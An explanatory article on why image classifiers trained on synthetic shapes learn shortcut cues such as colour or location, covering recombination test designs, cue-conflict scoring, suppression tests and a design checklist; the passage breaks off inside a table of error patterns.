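# Why vision models trained on synthetic shapes fail when features are recombined, and what the failures show about shortcuts

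## What the test is and why an ordinary test score is not enough

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "star" or "moon", to a picture. Engineers seldom write the rule that links the two. They show a neural network many labelled pictures, adjust it until its answers match the labels, and then measure how often it is right on new pictures of the same kind. A high score shows that the network has learned some rule that works on those pictures, but not which rule. One way to find out is to train the network on simple drawn shapes and then test it on the same colours, shapes, sizes and positions in new combinations.

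In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they contained fewer white pixels. A network could therefore classify every training image by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. This network, which had three fully connected layers (each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before), learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched category.

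To use the location rule, the network had to combine the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Stars and moons both occur in the top half of the image, and both occur in the left half, so neither coordinate alone can distinguish them. Judging by shape seems easier to a person, but that doesn't show which rule is easier for a network to learn.

A *factor* is a property of the image, such as shape, size or location, that the generator (the program that draws the image) sets independently. The settings of a factor are its *values*. A *combination* is one value for each factor under study, such as a star in the top right. The *in-distribution test* is the ordinary test, which uses new images with the same combinations, in the same proportions, as the training images. The *recombined test* uses images whose values all occurred in training but in combinations that were rare or absent there, such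 as a star in the top left. A *cue* is a factor that predicts the label in the training data, and the *intended cue* is the one the experimenter wants the model to use, in this case shape. A *shortcut* is a cue, or a rule built on it, that works on the in-distribution test and fails on the recombined test. Geirhos and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any rule that passes the ordinary test and fails on systematically different images.

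A network that had only memorised its training pictures would fail the ordinary test, and so would one that answered "star" whenever it found a white pixel. But when a network passes, the test can't show which of the remaining rules it learned.

### What training rewards

To train a classifier by gradient descent, we start with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers), measure the error between its predictions and the labels on the training images, and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A convolutional network applies the same small patches of weights across the whole image and builds up from local detail to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer.

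This procedure uses only the error and does not specify whether the network should rely on shape or location. The choice of network can make some rules harder to learn than others, but it is risky to assume that it rules any out. Geirhos and colleagues overstate the effect of design when they remark in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) built a task in which a small red block stood to the left or right of a green one, and the label depended only on that order. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. They then tested four-layer convolutional networks on two sets of images, one with the same placement and one with the placement swapped.

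| Treatment of the image border | Same placement | Swapped placement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual padding with zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wider padding with zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Image wrapped around at the edges | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The networks in the first two rows relied on location. They scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on the swapped set because location there always indicates the wrong answer. The networks get information about location from the image border, where the sliding patch either hangs partly over the edge or stops short of it. As a result, a filter can respond to a block near one edge and miss the same block near another. Stacked layers spread this effect far into the image.

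The two networks that couldn't use location scored lower on the ordinary, in-distribution test (left-hand column) than the other two. Someone choosing among the four by that score would have picked the unpadded network, which Kayhan and van Gemert interpret as relying only on location.

### Three colours by three shapes

Take a generator that draws one object per image, in red, blue or green, as a square, a circle or a triangle. That makes nine combinations. The classifier must answer 1, 2 or 3. In the training set every red object is a square with label 1, every blue object is a circle with label 2, and every green object is a triangle with label 3. This is a *fully correlated set*: the two cues always vary together, so each alone predicts every label. (An experimenter can also admit exceptions, or train on more of the nine combinations.)

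A colour rule outputs 1 for red, 2 for blue and 3 for green. A shape rule outputs 1 for squares, 2 for circles and 3 for triangles. Each cell below shows the colour rule's output first and the shape rule's second, with the training combinations in bold.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **1 / 1** | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Blue | 2 / 1 | **2 / 2** | 2 / 3 |
| Green | 3 / 1 | 3 / 2 | **3 / 3** |

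The two rules give the same correct answer in all three bold cells, so both score 100% in training. Both also score 100% on the in-distribution test, which draws new images from the same three cells, and more images from those cells can't separate them. In the other six cells, the rules always disagree. If shape is the intended cue, the shape rule scores 100% on those six and the colour rule scores 0%. On a test that uses all nine cells equally, the colour rule scores 33% because it is right only in the three bold cells.

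Many rules besides these two fit the training labels. A rule based on colour and shape assigns one of three labels to each of nine cells. Training settles three cells and leaves six open, so 3⁶ = 729 rules get a perfect score on the ordinary test. Most of them are strange (one might label red triangles 2 and green squares 1), and a network may be very unlikely to learn most of them. But that would be because of the network and its training procedure, since all 729 rules fit the training labels equally well.

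D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification. A training procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, and nothing in the procedure selects the one its users want. They distinguish this from failures in which using the wrong cue improves the score on such data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't contain, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the ordinary test. In the three-by-three set, by contrast, the shape rule already gives a perfect score on the ordinary test, so a network can't score higher by learning the colour rule instead.

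D'Amour and colleagues also found that training runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance choices, can produce predictors with different shortcuts. The result of a recombined test therefore applies to one trained network, and the same model trained from another seed may get a different result.

### Who decides which rule is intended

The labels are just the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and nothing in the training set determines whether 1 means "square" or "red". If the experimenter wants to sort objects by colour, then the colour rule is the intended one and shape is the shortcut. The network that scored 0% on the six new cells would then score 100% with the same weights.

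Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make the same point with a similar grid of three colours by three shapes. They note that a model may find colour easier to predict than shape, and that relying on colour will help it generalise if colour is the label but hurt it if shape is. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Kayhan and van Gemert, whose paper removes location information from networks, grant that a network should use location when it separates the classes, as it may in ordinary photographs, where sofas tend to be near the bottom and sky near the top.

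Whether the network has failed seems to depend on which rule the designer chose to count as correct, and the designer should state that choice before running the test. The network learned a rule that fits all three kinds of image and their labels, and nobody told it what to do with a red triangle. Its behaviour, however, doesn't depend on the designer's choice. If it answers 1 for red squares, red circles and red triangles, and also goes by colour for blue and green shapes, it is following the colour rule.

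### Why generated shapes, and which ones

This kind of test is hard to run with photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a collector who wants cows on beaches has to search for them, and someone then has to label everything in the picture that might serve as a cue. A generator can draw all nine cells in any proportion, and its settings give the value of every factor in each image. Three public image sets recur in this literature, and each contains every combination of its factors.

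In *dSprites* (2017), Matthey, Higgins and colleagues drew flat white shapes on black at 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset has one image for each combination of shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32), or 737,280 images in total. Because every shape is white, researchers who want to study colour against shape have to add the colours themselves, as Wiles and colleagues did.

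Each Shapes3D image is a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of a single solid object in a simple room. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, list ten hues each for the floor, the wall and the object, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations, which gives 480,000 images in all.

Gondal and colleagues (2019) built MPI3D from photographs, as described in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They mounted 3D-printed objects on a robot arm inside a shielded box and took 1,036,800 photographs, covering every combination of six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and forty positions of each of two joints. They also rendered the same scenes by computer, once crudely and once realistically. They took real photographs because synthetic images, though cheap and easy to control, lack the imperfections of real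 recordings, such as the colour fringes that lenses produce and the way real surfaces reflect light.

dSprites contains every combination of its factors exactly once, so if an experimenter splits the images at random, every test image shows a combination that the network has never seen, such as a particular heart at a particular size, angle and position. Even so, this is an in-distribution test. In a recombined test, combinations of the factors under study, such as colour and shape, are absent or rare in training, while the remaining factors vary freely in both the training and test sets.

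### Two other shifts to keep apart

Recombination is different from showing a network a new value of a factor, such as a purple square when no training image contained purple, or a new kind of noise, such as blur over the whole picture. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses separate splits to test recombination and new values. In its composition split, which tests recombination, a network might train on small hearts and large squares and be tested on small squares and large hearts. Its interpolation split withholds values from inside a factor's range, and its extrapolation split withholds values beyond a threshold. The paper leaves blur and noise to other benchmarks because they add something to the image that no training factor controlled.

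Wiles and colleagues supply a compact way to see the difference. Write the joint distribution of the label and some other factor as

p(label, factor) = p(label | factor) × p(factor).

In the running example, where shape is the label and colour is the other factor, recombination changes only the first term, the probability of each shape given the colour. Each colour makes up a third of the training images and, if the designer balances the test, a third of the test images. A new colour changes the second term, the probability of each colour, because a colour that had zero probability in training can now appear. Added noise can leave both terms unchanged and alter how the factors produce pixels, which Wiles and colleagues hold fixed between training and test.

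A network that misclassifies a purple square may have no useful response to purple, and one that misclassifies a blurred square may have failed to detect its edges. Neither explanation applies to a sharp red triangle, because red and triangles were both in the training set.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) deliberately combine shifts. One training set contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts on backgrounds of two colours, and the test adds the missing colour-shape pairings and a third background colour at the same time. They find that combined shifts are typically harder than single ones, although a very hard shift tends to dominate easier ones. This is a reason to keep the backgrounds fixed when testing which cue a network used, because if the pairings and background change together, the overall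 score can't show how much of the drop each change caused.

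## Choosing which feature combinations to train on

With three colours and three shapes, nine numbers describe the pairings in a training set: the share of images in each cell of the grid. A generator lets the experimenter set all nine, and three designs recur in the literature. The first puts every image in three cells, as in the fully correlated set, to test which feature the network relies on when either one predicts the label. The second puts most of the images in those three cells and scatters the rest over the other six, to measure how reliable a shortcut has to be before the network uses it instead of the intended feature. The third fills six cells and leaves three empty. The network still sees every colour and every shape, and the test shows whether it can combine them in new ways.

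All three designs can produce a network that gets red triangles wrong, so a researcher can easily run one design and draw a conclusion that only another would support.

### A set that leaves the choice open

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built fully correlated training sets from dSprites in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They drew each shape in four colours, giving 2,949,120 images, and chose which factors should vary together. When colour, shape, size and orientation each take three values, there are 81 possible combinations, but the training set contains only three.

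Every cue predicts the label equally well in this design, so if a network relies on one cue more than another, the cause must be how the cues look in pixels, or the network and its training. This makes it the right design for comparing cues.

This design can't show that a network is unable to use a cue, only that it prefers another. When Scimeca and colleagues left out colour, which their networks favoured, the networks relied on size instead. Such a preference depends on which other cues are available, and the design doesn't show how much contrary evidence would overturn it.

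### A shortcut that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the generator gains a fourth colour, yellow, and a fourth shape, the star. Shape determines the label, and each shape has a usual colour: red for squares, blue for circles, green for triangles and yellow for stars. The *match probability*, p, is the share of training images in which the colour agrees with the label. In the rest, the generator picks one of the other three colours at random. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction with four shapes and four textures.

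The shape rule now classifies every training image correctly, while the colour rule classifies only a fraction p correctly. A network that relies on colour therefore makes training errors unless it also memorises the exceptions.

Park and colleagues measure the strength of the shortcut by the information that the cue T carries about the label Y. For K classes,

I(Y;T) = log2 K + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(K − 1)).

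The first term is the uncertainty about the label before the colour is known. With four equally common labels, it is log2 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. The other two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the colour is known. Given the colour, the matching label has probability p, and each of the other K − 1 labels has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The formula assumes that the labels are equally common and that the mismatches are spread evenly across the other labels.

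At p = 0.25 with four classes, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 bits. Colour matches the label only as often as it would by chance, so it carries no information about the label. At p = 0.9, the sum is 2 − 0.137 − 0.491, or about 1.37 bits out of 2. The table gives more values, along with the number of images in each cell of a 12,000-image training set.

| Match probability | Information (bits) | Images per matched cell (4 cells) | Images per mismatched cell (12 cells) |
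|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 2,250 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 1.37 | 2,700 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 1.63 | 2,850 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1.90 | 2,970 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 3,000 | 0 |

Equal steps in p add very different amounts of information. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about a fifth of a bit, and going from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.21 bits. Evenly spaced settings will therefore include few in the range where the shortcut gains most of its strength. In one experiment, Park and colleagues put textures on handwritten digits in ten classes and trained simple classifiers on fixed image features. *Conflict accuracy*, the accuracy for the intended cue on images where the cues indicate different labels, fell from 0.589 at p = 0.1 to 0.383 at p = 0.75 and 0.005 at p = 1. About two-thirds of the drop came between the last two settings, but these results don't show where in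 that range it happened.

The meaning of p also depends on the number of classes. When p is 0.5, colour carries no information about shape with two classes, 0.21 of a possible 2 bits with four, and 0.74 of 3.32 bits with ten. Colour is also informative when p is below chance. If the colour never matches in the four-class case, red rules out "square", and colour carries 0.42 bits.

Two details of the generator can change the experiment without changing the reported p. If the generator picks the "other" colour from all four colours instead of the three that don't match, some picks will match by chance, and a nominal 0.9 becomes 0.925. The size of the training set also matters, because p sets the proportion of exceptions, not their number. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a set of 20,000 images of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with ten classes and a match probability of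 up to 0.95. At 0.95, there are about 1,000 mismatched images spread over 90 cells, or roughly 11 per cell. Ten times as many images at the same p would give the network ten times as many counterexamples, so a study should report the counts along with p.

This design doesn't test whether a network can handle a new pairing, since every pairing occurs in training unless p is 0 or 1.

### Withholding pairings but not values

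Testing whether a network can recombine features requires leaving some combinations out of training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe which combinations are included using two numbers, n and k. Each of two factors has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other factor. The network has to identify the value of each factor. Training uses n × k of the n² possible combinations, so the *coverage*, the share of possible combinations that occur in training, is k/n.

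With n = 4 and k = 2, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | withheld | withheld |
| Blue | withheld | train | train | withheld |
| Green | withheld | withheld | train | train |
| Yellow | train | withheld | withheld | train |

The rule pairs each colour with the shape at the same position in the list and the next k − 1 shapes, returning to the first shape after reaching the last. Every row and column then has the same number of filled cells, so no colour or shape is rarer than another.

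If k = 1, only the diagonal remains: red squares, blue circles, green triangles and yellow stars, so colour and shape are fully correlated again. A network with one output for colour and another for shape can get both right using colour alone, because nothing in training distinguishes "red" from "square". A failure at k = 1 therefore shows which cue the network used, but provides little evidence about whether it could have combined two factors it had learned separately.

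At k = 2, a network can no longer get the shape right every time from colour alone, because a red object is a square half the time and a circle the other half. But colour still carries some information about shape, which in a balanced grid is log2(n/k) bits. For n = 4, that is 2 bits at k = 1, 1 bit at k = 2 and 0.42 bits at k = 3. (A match probability of zero also gives 0.42 bits, because it leaves each colour with three of the four shapes.) The correlation disappears only when k = n, which leaves no combinations to withhold. So even this design leaves some room for a shortcut. At k = 2, a network that guessed shape from colour would be right on half of the training images and none of the withheld combinations.

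Raising k also adds images unless the experimenter uses fewer per combination. In an example from Uselis and colleagues, each combination appears at 8 positions and 12 rotations, which makes 96 images. The eight training combinations therefore supply 768 images, and twelve combinations, at k = 3, would supply 1,152. To test coverage alone, the experimenter can cut each combination to 64 images and keep the total at 768. Uselis and colleagues found that wider coverage improved accuracy on unseen combinations, while more images of the same combinations did little.

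### Withholding a corner, and withholding values

*Corner exclusion* leaves out a solid block of cells, such as every image in which the object is both large and on the right, whereas the cyclic grid scatters its empty cells. The training set still includes large objects on the left and small ones on the right. The method suits factors whose values have an order, such as size and position, and it can put a test image far from its nearest training image. Colour names and shapes have no natural order, so the experimenter has to choose arbitrarily which cells form the corner.

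Schott and colleagues use a corner exclusion for their composition split, and the excluded corner can contain most of the dataset. In their dSprites version, every training image has a horizontal position among the lowest three values, a vertical position among the lowest three, or an orientation among the lowest four. The test set is everything else, about 74% of the images. Their random split trains on a similarly small share, so a shortage of training images can't by itself explain why scores are lower on the composition split.

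Their other two splits remove values from training. Of the six sizes in dSprites, the interpolation split leaves out the second and fifth, and the extrapolation split leaves out the two largest. As with the purple square, an error on the largest hearts is therefore not evidence about combining. An easy way to check any split is to list the values of each factor in the training set. If the test set contains a value that isn't on the list, it tests more than recombination.

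With three or more factors, "unseen combination" becomes ambiguous. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the test image is a small blue cube. The experimenter might withhold only small blue cubes from training, leaving in other small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, or might withhold all of those as well. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference with an index c, the smallest number of factor values that any test image shares with its closest training image. Here c is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. At c = 0 the split becomes extrapolation, and at c = 3 it is an in-distribution test.

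A network that has learned "small cube" as a single unit can pass at c = 2, because it has seen small cubes in other colours, but not at c = 1. Camposampiero and colleagues found that scores mostly rose with c, so two studies of "unseen combinations" may disagree only because they used different values of c.

### Faults that look like findings

An experimenter can catch many mistakes by also training a reference network on all the combinations, with the same total number of images as the main network. If this network scores below 100% on held-out images drawn at random from every combination, something may be wrong with the images or labels. If it scores lower on just the combinations withheld from the main network, those combinations are harder for some reason besides being new to the main network.

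**Shapes that look alike after rotation.** A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same but has a different orientation label, so no network can tell which label is right. Schott and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to predict the factor values in the original dSprites. It scored 92.7% on the random split, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. When they limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, the score rose to 100% on the random split and from 56.5% to 81.0% on the composition split. The restriction also changed the images in the split, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but ambiguous labels probably caused some of what looked like a failure to recombine. Scimeca and colleagues give all identical rotations one label, and Uselis and colleagues use only the heart from dSprites. The duplicates do no harm if orientation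 varies but the network doesn't have to predict it.

Shapes with the same nominal size can differ in area. In a box 20 pixels wide and high, a square covers 400 pixels, a circle about 314 and a triangle 200, which is close to the 196 pixels covered by a square in a 14-pixel box. If a network has learned to estimate size from area, it will classify large triangles as small, and it will consistently underestimate the size of triangles and overestimate the size of squares. The reference network doesn't reveal this fault, because it is trained on triangles at every size and can learn a separate correction for them. It therefore passes while the main network fails, and the failure looks like an inability to combine shape with size. Redrawing the shapes to have equal area at each nominal size and training again will show whether the differences in area caused the failure.

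Area can also predict the shape, as the number of white pixels did for stars and moons. A random split won't reveal this shortcut either, because area predicts shape in the test images too. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate the radius of a drawn circle as √(area/π). An experimenter could define size this way for every shape, so that shapes of the same size have the same area.

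Factors with different numbers of values can't be paired one to one. If an experimenter adds four colours to the three shapes in dSprites, a fully correlated set must either drop a colour or give two colours the same label. If two colours share a label, the colour rule has to group them while the shape rule has nothing to group, so the comparison between the cues is no longer fair. If the network has to name both factors, chance is 25% for colour and 33% for shape, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Scimeca and colleagues cut every factor to the number of values of the smallest one. An apparent preference for one cue might then depend on which colours were kept, so it is worth repeating the experiment with a different selection.

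A similar problem arises when n changes. Uselis and colleagues spread the chosen values evenly across the range. With eight hues available, n = 2 uses two that are far apart, while n = 8 uses all of them, including close neighbours. A larger grid therefore also requires finer distinctions, and a reference network at each n will show how much harder that makes the task.

Nuisance factors, which the experimenter isn't studying, can become extra cues if they aren't randomised. In a study of colour and shape, for example, position becomes a cue if the generator happens to draw most squares near the top. Scimeca and colleagues found something similar in photographs of faces. They trained networks on faces in which age, gender and ethnicity, with two values each, always varied together. The networks scored 100% on new faces of the same kind. If they had used just one of the three cues, they would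 also have scored 100% for that cue on recombined faces and 50% for the other two, but no cue came near 100%. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled. A mixed rule could also produce such a pattern, since a majority vote among the three cues would score 75% for each. The pattern is therefore a reason to look for an unlabelled cue, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

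It is easy to look for shortcuts in generated images because the experimenter can check before training whether the nuisance settings alone predict the label better than chance. The generator in *Complexity Induction* (2026), an experiment with three shapes and four colours, randomises position, size, rotation and shade, and adds noise to every image.

**One output per combination.** A designer might give the network nine outputs, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as "red square", and withhold three of the combinations. The outputs for those three are never correct in training, so training only lowers them. The network will score about 0% on the withheld combinations with every seed, however well its features represent colour and shape. The reference network will do well because it had training examples for every output, so the design fault again looks like a finding. Counting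 the training images for which each output is correct will reveal the fault.

The remedy is to give the network one output per factor, as Uselis and colleagues do. This makes the right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network with two separate outputs may still produce only the pairs of answers that occurred in training.

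Sethi and colleagues trained image generators to draw an arrow at a requested angle and tested them on angles outside the training range. Of ten networks that differed only in their random seed, four had an average error below 2 degrees, three had average errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had average errors above 30 degrees. A study that trained only one network could have reported success or failure depending on the seed.

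Experiments also need repeating with different withheld cells. *Complexity Induction* has two versions, one without red circles and yellow triangles and the other without green circles and blue triangles. Two versions are better than one, but both withhold only circles and triangles, so a difficulty peculiar to rectangles would go unnoticed. The cyclic rule of Uselis and colleagues always withholds the same cells for a given n and k, which makes their split easy to reproduce but ties the result to one pattern.

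### A checklist for three colours and three shapes

Suppose the question is whether a network can combine colours and shapes that it has seen only in other pairings.

1. **Outputs.** Give the network one output for colour and one for shape, with three answers each.
2. **Training cells.** Use k = 2. Train on red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares, and withhold red triangles, blue squares and green circles. Confirm that every colour and every shape occurs in training.
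3. **Area.** Draw the shapes at equal area. For 300 pixels, that means a square with sides of 17.3 pixels, a circle with a radius of 9.8 and an equilateral triangle with sides of 26.3. Count the pixels in the finished images, since rounding will shift them a little.
4. **Nuisance factors.** Draw position, rotation, size and shade at random in the same way for all nine cells, and check that they don't predict colour or shape. Don't ask the network to report rotation, which means nothing for a circle.
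5. **Reference network.** If the main network trains on 6,000 images, 1,000 per cell, train the reference network on 6,000 images spread over all nine cells, about 667 per cell. Look at its scores before reading the main result.
6. **Repeats.** There are six ways to withhold three cells so that each colour and each shape loses exactly one partner. Use all six, with five seeds each. Thirty small networks on 64-by-64-pixel images are cheap to train.
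7. **If the question is about preference,** keep only three cells, one per colour and shape, and use a single output with labels 1, 2 and 3. Repeat over the six possible ways of pairing colours with shapes.
8. **If the question is how reliable colour must be,** make shape the label and vary the match probability. With three classes, chance is 1/3 and the maximum is 1.58 bits. A match probability of 0.9 gives 1.02 bits, so place several settings above it.

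## Building the recombined test and reading its scores

A red triangle has label 1 by colour and label 3 by shape, so accuracy on a recombined test is undefined until the experimenter chooses which feature determines the correct label.

Scimeca and colleagues deal with this by labelling the same test images once per cue. The generator's settings already contain the labels, so the experimenter only needs a table that lists, for each image, the network's answer and the label indicated by each cue, such as colour or shape. Comparing the answers with each column of labels gives one score per cue.

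### One score per cue

Suppose there are K cues with L values each, and number each value by the label it had in training. Scimeca and colleagues define the accuracy of a network f for cue k as

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k].

The sum runs over all L^K combinations (i_1, …, i_K), and X is a random image of the given combination. The score is the share of images on which the network's answer agrees with cue k, computed for each combination and then averaged over all of them. The paper prints the divisor as L^k, where k is the cue's number, but this must be a misprint for L^K, because with three cues of three values each, a network that followed the first cue perfectly would score 27/3 = 9 instead of 1.

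With L labels, a network that scores 1 on one cue scores exactly 1/L on every other cue. For example, a network that goes by colour might give label 1 to every red object. Only one in L of those objects has the shape that goes with label 1, so the network scores 1/L on shape.

Colour, shape and size with three values each give 27 combinations, and a fully correlated training set contains three of them. The table compares the shape accuracy of a network that follows colour perfectly with that of a network that guesses.

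| Test images | Colour rule, scored for shape | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 combinations | 9/27 (33%) | 33% |
| The 24 combinations absent from training | 6/24 (25%) | 33% |
| The 6 combinations where all three cues disagree | 0/6 (0%) | 33% |

Colour and shape indicate the same label in nine of the 27 cells. Three of those nine are the training combinations, and in the other six only size indicates a different label. Once the experimenter removes all nine, the colour rule never gives the same answer as the shape rule.

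Shape accuracy over all combinations therefore can't distinguish a network that follows colour from one that guesses. Colour accuracy can (100% against 33%), but only if the experimenter thought to label colour. On images where all the cues disagree, guessing gets a third of the shapes right, so a shape score well below a third is evidence that the network is following some other rule, even without a colour score.

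The strength of that evidence depends on the number of cells as well as the number of images. A network might assign an arbitrary label to each new combination and give every image in that cell the same label. It would then miss the shape label in all six cells with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, and match colour in all six with probability (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729, however many images the test contained. A shape score of zero from one network is therefore only suggestive, but a perfect match with colour is hard to attribute to chance.

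### Counting where the answers go

Conflict accuracy counts only the answers that match the intended cue. The *cue-choice rate* is the share of conflict images on which the network gives the label indicated by a given cue, so an experimenter can calculate it for every cue on the list.

In the textured-digit experiment described earlier, Park and colleagues report that as the match probability rose from 0.75 to 1, conflict accuracy collapsed, the share of answers that gave the texture's label rose from 31.3% to 97.5%, and the share that matched neither cue fell from 30.4% to 2%. Conflict accuracy alone would show that the classifiers got worse at naming digits, but not that nearly all their errors had become texture answers.

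In some designs, every possible answer matches a cue. With three cues and three values, when the cues all disagree, each label belongs to one of them, so even a random answer counts as following a cue. Using more values than cues avoids this. With two cues and four values, random guessing matches each cue 25% of the time and neither cue 50% of the time, whereas a network that divides its answers between the two cues always matches one of them.

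Researchers often combine the two rates into a ratio by dividing the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise because texture answers became rarer, even if shape answers did not increase.

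They also object to scoring methods that consider only a preselected set of labels. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, but the scorer allows only cat and dog, the network gets credit for "cat". On the best-known set of shape-texture conflict images, convolutional networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet averaged 4% shape and 21% texture answers when every label was allowed, and 20% and 30% with the restricted list. Calculated from those averages, shape's share of the shape and texture answers combined was 16% with every label and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images. It is safer to allow every label and report the shape rate, the texture rate and the percentage of answers that match neither.

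A high colour-choice rate isn't always a fault either. If neither cue is perfectly reliable in training, even an optimal classifier would sometimes choose by colour.

### Removing one cue at a time

A conflict test shows which cue prevails when both are present, but not whether the network also learned the cue that lost. To find out, the experimenter can remove one cue and leave the other, which is called *suppression*. Park and colleagues do this in both directions. They measure how often the network names the object when the texture is gone, and how often it gives the texture's label when the object is mostly gone.

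These tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a texture laid over each photograph. The classifiers were again simple ones trained on fixed image features, and random guessing would score 0.1.

| Match probability in training | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice in conflict | Accuracy, texture removed | Texture choice, object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
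| 0.10 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.659 | 0.107 |
| 0.75 | 0.449 | 0.293 | 0.627 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.855 | 0.356 | 0.837 |
| 1, with degraded images | 0.056 | 0.773 | 0.129 | 0.981 |

Look at the row for a match probability of 1 with normal images. Conflict accuracy is close to chance, as if the classifiers had learned almost nothing about the objects. But when the texture is gone they name 35.6% of the objects correctly, so they had learned something that the texture outweighed. After training on degraded images, removing the texture barely helps. (Clean photographs may also have been unfamiliar to those classifiers, which would lower the score for a different reason.)

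The two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model may prefer one cue when cues conflict because that cue is more salient, yet depend mainly on another in ordinary images. They measure dependence on a cue as accuracy after suppressing it divided by accuracy before. The difference between preference and dependence is part of a long dispute about ImageNet models.

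Drawing every generated shape in grey removes colour as a cue, but if no training object was grey, it also introduces a new value, and a network might fail for that reason instead. One way to separate the two causes is to test with the cue randomised as well as removed. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with a position that indicated the class. They tested networks on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place over a random photograph. A network that doesn't use the box does equally well on the first three sets and fails when the photograph is random. A network that uses only the box does well over a random photograph but fails when the box is missing or randomly placed. If a network does well with a randomised cue but not with a missing one, the unfamiliar look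 of the image is the likelier cause of the failure.

Suppression can also damage the cue it is meant to preserve. When Burgert and colleagues tested their transformations on 800 photographs, a Gaussian blur that cut their texture measure to 35% of its original value also cut their shape measure to 66%. A generator avoids this because it can redraw a shape in a different colour without changing its edges.

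Comparing the size of two drops is harder. If blurring costs a network 20 points and distorting the outline costs it 40, the network may depend more on shape, or the distortion may simply have destroyed more of the information about the class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimate the damage separately from the network under test. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between class averages divided by the spread within classes. Their index of damage is

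1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean),

and they compare blur with distortion only where the index is similar. Doing so reversed the verdict for all five convolutional networks they tested. The index depends on the chosen features, which may miss damage that matters to a network. With generated shapes, an experimenter can sidestep the problem by removing each cue completely, so that neither test image contains any information about the missing cue. Faded colours or softened outlines bring the problem back.

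### What the errors look like

The pattern of wrong answers is usually more informative than their number. For each of five patterns, the table gives the most obvious interpretation, an alternative explanation and a way to decide between them. The reference network is the one trained on all combinations.

| Pattern on new combinations | First reading | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
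|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow another cue | The network learned a shortcut | The intended cue is hard to see in these images | Score the reference network for the intended cue on the same images |
| Answers scatter | The network has no consistent rule for new combinations | Each combination gets a fixed answer, and the mixture looks random | Tabulate the answers by combination, one network at a time |
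| Answers go to the nearest trained combination | The network judges by overall similarity to training images | Most near misses land on a trained combination anyway | Compare with the share expected by chance, then retrain without the neighbouring combinations |
| One factor is right and the other wrong | The network infers one factor from the other | The second factor is harder to see | Score the reference network, and check whether the wrong answers are usual partners of the first factor |
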